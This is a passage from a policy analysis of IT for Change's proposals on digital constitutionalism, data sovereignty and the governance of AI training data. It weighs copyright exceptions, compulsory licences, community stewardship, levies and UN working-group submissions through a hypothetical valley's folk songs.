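### Is "constitutionalism" the right word?

The term "digital constitutionalism" is older than Chami's use of it, and scholars disagree about whether it has a definite meaning. Yilma (*Reimagining digital constitutionalism*, 2025) traces it to a 2010 doctoral thesis by Nicolas Suzor, who wanted to limit the power of companies that run online communities. After Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the United States and its allies in 2013, campaigners and some governments wrote many "bills of rights" for the internet, and scholars applied the term to those. More recently, writers have stretched it to cover European regulations and even the Oversight Board that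 Meta created to review its content decisions.

The critics address the field and do not name Chami, so each objection needs checking against what she and Gurumurthy propose.

One of them, Róisín Costello, thinks the field borrows the prestige of constitutions without their substance. According to Yilma, she argues that a constitution needs structural limits on power, binding rules, clear and non-arbitrary enforcement, and respect for fundamental rights, and that company policies meet only the last requirement, so the label falsely reassures users. Her main criticism doesn't apply to Gurumurthy and Chami, who want binding rules and distrust corporate self-regulation. But they don't explain how the rules would be enforced. They and their colleagues also used the label loosely in April 2024, when they applied it to a draft that, on their own reading, did not commit states to regulating companies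 for human rights.

Yilma, a founding member of the Digital Constitutionalism Network, defends the term as the name for an unfinished, aspirational discussion that influences law slowly. The post-Snowden campaigns, for example, fed into UN resolutions on privacy. That fairly describes what Gurumurthy and Chami have achieved so far, but they ask for more than this: a binding order.

In *Critique of digital constitutionalism*, Angelo Golia wants scholars in the field to question the liberal, state-centred theory they inherited. His criticism of liberalism hardly applies to Chami, who starts from groups and economic power, but his criticism of state-centred theory does, because she and Gurumurthy seek global principles through negotiations between governments at the UN.

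Petros Terzis makes a more radical objection in *Against digital constitutionalism* (2024). He argues that constitutions treat people as citizens who can change the rules, while digital companies treat them as a source of data. He adds that the law helped create these companies' power, through contracts for example, so it is misleading to say they operate in a legal vacuum. Gurumurthy and Chami would agree with nearly all of this, since they too blame trade and intellectual property law, and their argument is about how companies produce value from data. His objection still applies to them as a practical risk, because if governments adopt the constitutional principles but leave the business model alone, the principles may mostly make that model look legitimate.

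Anushka Mittal, whose earlier work IT for Change featured in its annual report, favours a constitutional approach to global data law but raises the criticism most damaging to Chami's version. In *Constitutionalism to Decolonize Global Data Law Development* (2024), Mittal warns that if states are the only parties to the negotiation, the result can hide inequality within them.

South Africa's social security agency, for example, hired a private company to pay welfare grants across the country, using biometric data to identify recipients. After a legal challenge to the tender, the government did so little to replace the company that its contract had to be extended, and the Post Office took over only in 2018. Meanwhile, the company's parent used citizens' data for marketing and to sell credit. A court order helped the recipients by barring the company from even inviting them to "opt in" to marketing,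 whereas a treaty that strengthened South Africa's control over its data would have done nothing for them.

India's experience is less encouraging. The Supreme Court struck down a provision that let private companies use Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, for their own purposes. Start-ups found workarounds, and in 2020 the government issued rules that allowed Aadhaar to be used for broad aims such as "good governance". Mittal still regards the judgment as a promising first step, although the court avoided deciding who owns data and how it may flow.

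Gurumurthy and Chami want peoples, not only nations, to have rights over data, and they have criticised India's government for acting as an owner of data. But a government can accept the "policy autonomy" demanded at the UN and still ignore its own communities' rights over data. Their framework would need a way for a community to bring a claim against its own state, and they have not proposed one.

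### Is sovereignty the right ideal?

Sovereignty normally means final authority over something with a boundary, such as a territory or one's own body. Data about relationships has no such boundary. A record of a pregnancy also concerns the other parent, and a genetic test reveals something about a sister who never took it. These people cannot each have final authority over the same data.

Gurumurthy and Chami raise part of this objection themselves. They warn against treating sovereignty as "possessive individualism", the view that people own themselves and owe nothing to society, because it ignores how people depend on one another. They propose moving control from individuals to collectives. This deals with the case of the woman whose neighbours' data reveals information about her, but collectives overlap too, so the same difficulty arises between them. The sisters, for example, may belong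 to different patient groups that want different things from the same genetic database.

Their best defence is that by "sovereignty" they mean forming a collective will about the purposes of data, not having final authority. They want the law to recognise the claim of "each data community". On this reading, a patient group would have a right to take part in decisions about the database and to share in its benefits, but no right to overrule everyone else. That position is reasonable, but "democratic control" would describe it better. The word "sovereignty" is useful in UN negotiations because it appeals to governments that resent foreign platforms, but those governments may also take it to mean that the final say belongs to them.

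## AI training data and IT for Change's policy submissions

The semi-commons would open up a company's raw data but let the company keep whatever it derived from that data. A generative AI model is an extreme case of derived data, because it absorbs patterns from so many sources that nobody can easily trace or withdraw one contributor's share.

In a hypothetical valley, people sing as they harvest. In the 1990s a university recorded 400 of their songs and later put the recordings online. A company copies them, along with about ten million other tracks, to train a model that generates music. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly after each batch of tracks, until its output resembles the recordings. No part of the finished model corresponds to a particular song. Leaving out one song would have changed almost nothing, and the surest way to remove all 400 is to train the model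 again without them. The singers may never learn that the company used their songs.

Together, though, the 400 recordings may be nearly all the relevant training data the model has when a subscriber asks for a harvest song in the valley's style. The taxi drivers' ride logs were likewise valuable mainly in bulk. Training data therefore fits a collective claim better than an individual one, but the collective still has to show what it contributed.

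### The 2026 brief on the cultural commons

IT for Change's June 2026 issue brief, *Governing AI for the Cultural Commons*, addresses this problem for culture in general. The organisation produced it for UNESCO's AI ethics network of civil society groups and academics. Chami worked on the brief's concept and research framework and reviewed it, but she is not an author. She and Gurumurthy also supplied the research framework for a 2026 report on data commons by the Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that promotes open data.

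The groundwork for the brief included a roundtable of lawyers, artists and researchers in New Delhi on 17 February 2026. Chami attended, but the event report, IT for Change's *Cultural Rights, Innovation, and Development in the AI moment* (2026), attributes its individual comments to other people.

In the brief, IT for Change argues that intellectual property law favours AI companies because copyright exceptions let them take cultural material without permission, while trade secrets and patents protect the systems they build from it. Akshat Agarwal, a lawyer at the roundtable, described a similar "double enclosure", in which companies turn public knowledge into proprietary models and then restrict access to those models. In the valley's case, the company could copy the songs without permission, and the singers would have no right to see what it had copied.

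Copyright exceptions and trade secret protection are legally consistent, since the exceptions usually concern published works and trade secrets concern information that a company has kept to itself. The complaint is about who benefits. It applies less to developers that release their models for anyone to download, although many still keep their training data private.

Agarwal thought stronger copyright would be a "category error" as a remedy, because copyright protects particular works while AI threatens whole occupations. A session musician who has never released a recording can lose work to AI, and royalties for other people's recordings would not help. Jai Vipra, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on economic rights over data, objected at the roundtable that artistic work is a product of collective labour and fits poorly with individual property rights.

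The brief proposes four remedies: community stewardship, global rules for training data, public AI infrastructure, and levies. The roundtable report and a December 2025 joint submission to the UN show how each might work.

### The valley's songs under three sets of rules

If the law has a copyright exception for AI training, the company trains its model for free and the valley's people get nothing. Some exceptions let rights holders opt out, but the valley's people probably don't hold the rights. Nobody knows who composed the songs, so copyright is likely to cover only the recordings, which the university made.

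India has considered a second approach, a compulsory licence for AI training, which a committee of its Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed in December 2025. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully, and rights holders could not refuse. In return, developers would pay royalties, which a central body would collect and distribute. The university would benefit, because it might receive a small payment for its recordings. The singers would still have no say and would probably be paid only if they held rights in the performances. Sundar Athreya H of KIIT Law School told the roundtable that the proposal illustrated the pitfalls of using copyright reform to address the enclosure of creative work.

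Under community stewardship, the people of the valley would set terms before anyone trained a model on the songs. They might allow the use of harvest songs but not funeral songs, and ask for credit, free use of the model and money for a singing school.

| Rules | Can the valley refuse? | Who gets paid? |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright exception | No | Nobody |
| India's proposed licence | No | Rights holders, probably the university |
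| Community stewardship | Yes, before training | The valley, if its terms require payment |

*Track 3* (Gurumurthy, 2025), a submission to a UN working group on data governance, describes the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, a licence for African datasets designed for language technology. Anyone who modifies a dataset must share the new version under the same licence. Users from outside Africa and the developing world must pay royalties or provide some other benefit to the dataset's African owners.

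Stewardship is clearly the best of the three for the valley, but a licence matters only if the company needs one. If a copyright exception lets anyone train on published recordings, the company can ignore the valley's terms. The university could put the recordings behind a login and make every visitor accept a contract, but then the recordings would no longer be open to the public. Ramya Chandrasekhar, a researcher at the French National Centre for Scientific Research, recommended community licences at the roundtable while opposing any expansion of intellectual property. The two positions are hard to reconcile unless some other law obliges companies to respect the licences.

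The people of the valley would also need someone to negotiate for them. K. M. Gopakumar of the Third World Network, an advocacy group, wanted states to give communities legal personality so that they could hold and enforce rights. That would help once the people of the valley had agreed on their representatives, but it would not settle what to do if people in the next valley sang the same songs and were willing to license them for less.

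### Global rules for training data

The *Joint Submission to the Call for Input for EMRTD Study* (2025), by IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice, proposes the kind of law that stewardship would need. The two organisations wrote it for a UN expert body studying AI, cultural rights and the right to development, and did not name individual authors.

They ask for a global framework with four requirements:

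- Developers would publish reasonably detailed summaries of their training data, as the EU's AI Act requires.
- Communities whose data "significantly contributed" to a model would get free or preferential access to it.
- Those communities would also receive a fair share of the revenue.
- Common standards would govern provenance, meaning records of where training data came from.

The submission would also limit "fair learning", a proposal by legal scholars to let AI developers train on copyrighted works under certain conditions. IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice would allow it only if the model's output did not compete significantly with the original creators as a substitute. They want a stricter test for traditional knowledge, and they want communities to have a right to inspect and reuse data derived from their culture. If hotels in the valley stopped hiring singers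 and played generated harvest songs instead, the company would probably fail the test.

Two further proposals concern ownership law. One is for national laws to protect Indigenous cultural expressions permanently, which could cover melodies that copyright does not. The other is for courts to apply "thin trade secrecy", under which a dataset that counted as a trade secret would not be protected where there was a compelling public interest in disclosing it.

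The access and revenue requirements depend on tracing, which is the original difficulty. The singers could not tell from a summary that mentions "folk music from online archives" whether the company had used their songs. They would need provenance records for each collection, so the fourth requirement matters more than its last place on the list suggests.

The submission doesn't propose a formula for sharing revenue, and even with perfect records, the choice of formula could make the right almost worthless. Suppose the company earns $100 million a year from its model and sets aside a tenth for the sources of its training data. If it divides the money by number of tracks, the valley's 400 songs out of ten million earn about $400 a year. Payment for each request in the valley's style might bring in more, but the company would have to log and classify customers' requests.

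The two organisations' own precedent also raises a concern about enforcement. They cite the Seeds Treaty, a binding agreement that gives plant breeders access to a shared pool of crop genetic material and provides for sharing the benefits with farmers. By their account, the seed industry has profited from this access but does not contribute to the treaty's benefit-sharing fund. It also treats digital genetic sequences as exempt, much as the sequence databases bypassed the Nagoya Protocol. They conclude that the rules for AI must be enforceable.

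### Levies and public AI infrastructure

A levy would not require tracing, because a tax authority can measure an AI company's sales without knowing which songs it used. Paul Keller of the Open Future Foundation argued at the roundtable that intellectual property law concentrates on the training stage, when value is diffuse and hard to attribute. Keller would instead tax AI companies when they deploy their systems. Vipra supported the principle with Thomas Paine's eighteenth-century theory of ground rent, under which landowners owe the community something for enclosing land that used to be common.

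IT for Change suggests spending such money on cultural institutions and scholarships for artists, as well as on compensation. Agarwal gave the example of Nepal, where compulsory fees from users of folk culture support the traditions as a whole rather than individual artists. Collective support like this would help the session musician more than a royalty would, because it can reach people whose work the company never copied.

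However, a levy alone would give the valley no control over its songs. Jim Thomas, a researcher who studies the use of AI in biology, raised this problem about the Cali Fund, which governments created under the UN biodiversity convention to collect payments from businesses that use digital genetic sequences. Thomas fears that pooling the payments will give communities less say in decisions about their own genetic resources. Gopakumar added that such schemes remain limited and voluntary. A compulsory levy would address Gopakumar's complaint but not Thomas's.

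In the roundtable report, IT for Change proposes combining the two approaches. Communities could negotiate how others turn their knowledge into data, with a right to opt out, and companies would pay compulsory fees into a common pool. The combination makes sense because the valley's community can make decisions about 400 identifiable recordings, but no community could negotiate over the millions of ordinary web pages in a typical training set, which the fees would cover.

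The levy could also help pay for public AI infrastructure. Keller wants this infrastructure under public control, though not necessarily state control, and compares it to public broadcasting. In the UN submission, Gurumurthy proposes that an institution like CERN run an international service that would rent out computing power on demand and provide datasets through a shared interface.

Part of the case for public infrastructure is the risk of depending on commercial models. Victor Pavarin of InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre, told the roundtable that giving foreign companies more Brazilian data would make their models more representative but leave Brazil as a supplier of data and a passive customer. Similarly, supplying more recordings might give the valley a more accurate model of its own music, but it would then have to rent that model. A public alternative, however, would need enough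 money to keep up with commercial models, and neither text estimates the cost.

### Opt-outs, open knowledge and the cost to small developers

The Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, prefers opt-outs and voluntary licences. Rights holders could then refuse, which India's proposed licence would not allow, or negotiate a price. This should suit a record label with a large catalogue and a legal department, but it would do little for the valley, which has no copyright and so could not opt out. Opting out also comes too late for recordings that a company has already copied. At the roundtable, Abhineet Nayyar of IT for Change also doubted that paying individuals through data marketplaces would be viable.

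Tighter control could also reduce the knowledge that everyone may use. Some publishers already block the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, because they fear that AI companies will train on its copies. Historians lose access to those pages too. Community licences could have a similar effect, because a linguist who wanted to combine 20 collections of songs might have to satisfy 20 sets of conditions.

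Gopakumar replies that Indigenous communities do not regard their knowledge as part of the public domain. That is convincing for funeral songs that the valley never meant to share with strangers, but less so for Wikipedia, whose volunteers chose an open licence. Rohini Lakshané, an independent researcher, complained at the roundtable that AI companies turn this volunteer work into private profit and give nothing back. But new restrictions on reuse would also affect schools and small publishers that rely on the open licence. A levy has an advantage here because it can charge companies for commercial AI without restricting anyone's access.

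The cost to developers in the Global South is a harder problem for IT for Change, because they are among the people it most wants to help. A start-up in Accra that builds a speech tool for several local languages might need a dozen communities' permission and provenance records for every file. A large American company can spread the same costs over many more customers.

The organisation has several partial replies. The African licence has easier terms for developers from poorer countries, and public infrastructure would lower their other costs. Weaker trade secret protection would also help them, because it currently lets the first companies to collect data keep it from later ones. But the start-up would still have paperwork, and a large company might try to qualify for the easier terms through a local subsidiary. Collecting the levy only above a certain level of revenue would spare most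 small firms. There is no equally simple fix for stewardship, because a small company can misuse a funeral song as easily as a large one.

### The UN working group on data governance

The UN body best placed to take up these ideas is the working group that the Global Digital Compact created, which has 27 state and 27 non-state members. In August 2025 Gurumurthy sent it two submissions, one on the principles of data governance and one on sharing the benefits of data. Chami and three colleagues provided research support for both.

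Gurumurthy (2025), in *Submission to the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance*, argues that several commonly accepted principles conflict. For instance, open access can conflict with equity because large companies tend to gain the most from open government data. She proposes "bounded openness", a term from the debate over genetic sequences. Shared data would come with conditions, so that some of the value people create with it returns to the public domain.

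She also refines the criticism of interoperability that she and Chami made in 2024. She supports interoperability between different levels of a market, such as letting a phone run several app stores. But she warns that interoperability between direct competitors, such as a dominant social network and a small one, could strengthen the dominant firm. This is debatable, since connecting the two networks would also let people leave the larger one without losing touch with their friends.

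In the submission on benefits, Gurumurthy calls for a "global data constitutionalism for development" and gives the phrase a more detailed meaning than it had in 2021. She builds it on "data solidarity", an idea she takes from El-Sayed, Kickbusch and Prainsack. Data solidarity has three parts: supporting uses of data that create public value, banning or strictly regulating those that carry serious risks, and taxing those that are profitable but have little public value. The third part closely resembles the levy and might apply to the company's music model.

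Gurumurthy also goes further than the semi-commons proposal. She would give people a share of the profits from their data and make companies give policymakers "enriched" datasets as well as raw ones when the public interest requires it. This narrows the gap on derived data but does not cover trained models.

Gurumurthy now also wants regulation to depend on how data is used instead of whether it is personal, which affects the foundations of the earlier work. This is a better basis for protecting groups, as the smart-home example suggested, and it suits AI training, where personal and non-personal material end up in the same model. But it fits awkwardly with India's 2020 proposal, which depended on the distinction and which she still recommends as one possible model.

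Gurumurthy defines data sovereignty as "a country's and its people's ability to manage their data", and she wants decisions made at the most appropriate level, from local to global. This doesn't settle who would prevail if a government licensed the valley's songs against the singers' wishes.

The working group has moved slowly. The UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance's *Terms of Reference* (2025) require a progress report to the 81st session of the UN General Assembly, which opened in September 2026. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the group was still preparing the report that autumn. UNCTAD listed the *7th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* for 8–9 September and an eighth for 4–5 November.

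Some of the vocabulary overlaps. Gurumurthy (2026) notes in *Why a cross-track approach is necessary* that one of the group's four tracks is about sharing the benefits of data. That topic comes from the Compact, so it is not evidence of IT for Change's influence. An early draft of the progress report, quoted by Data4SDGs, acknowledges that AI systems "depend on data quality, provenance, transparency, and accountability". Provenance and transparency are also two of the four requirements in the December submission. But the quoted sentence treats them as conditions for AI systems and does not give communities a right to refuse or to be paid.
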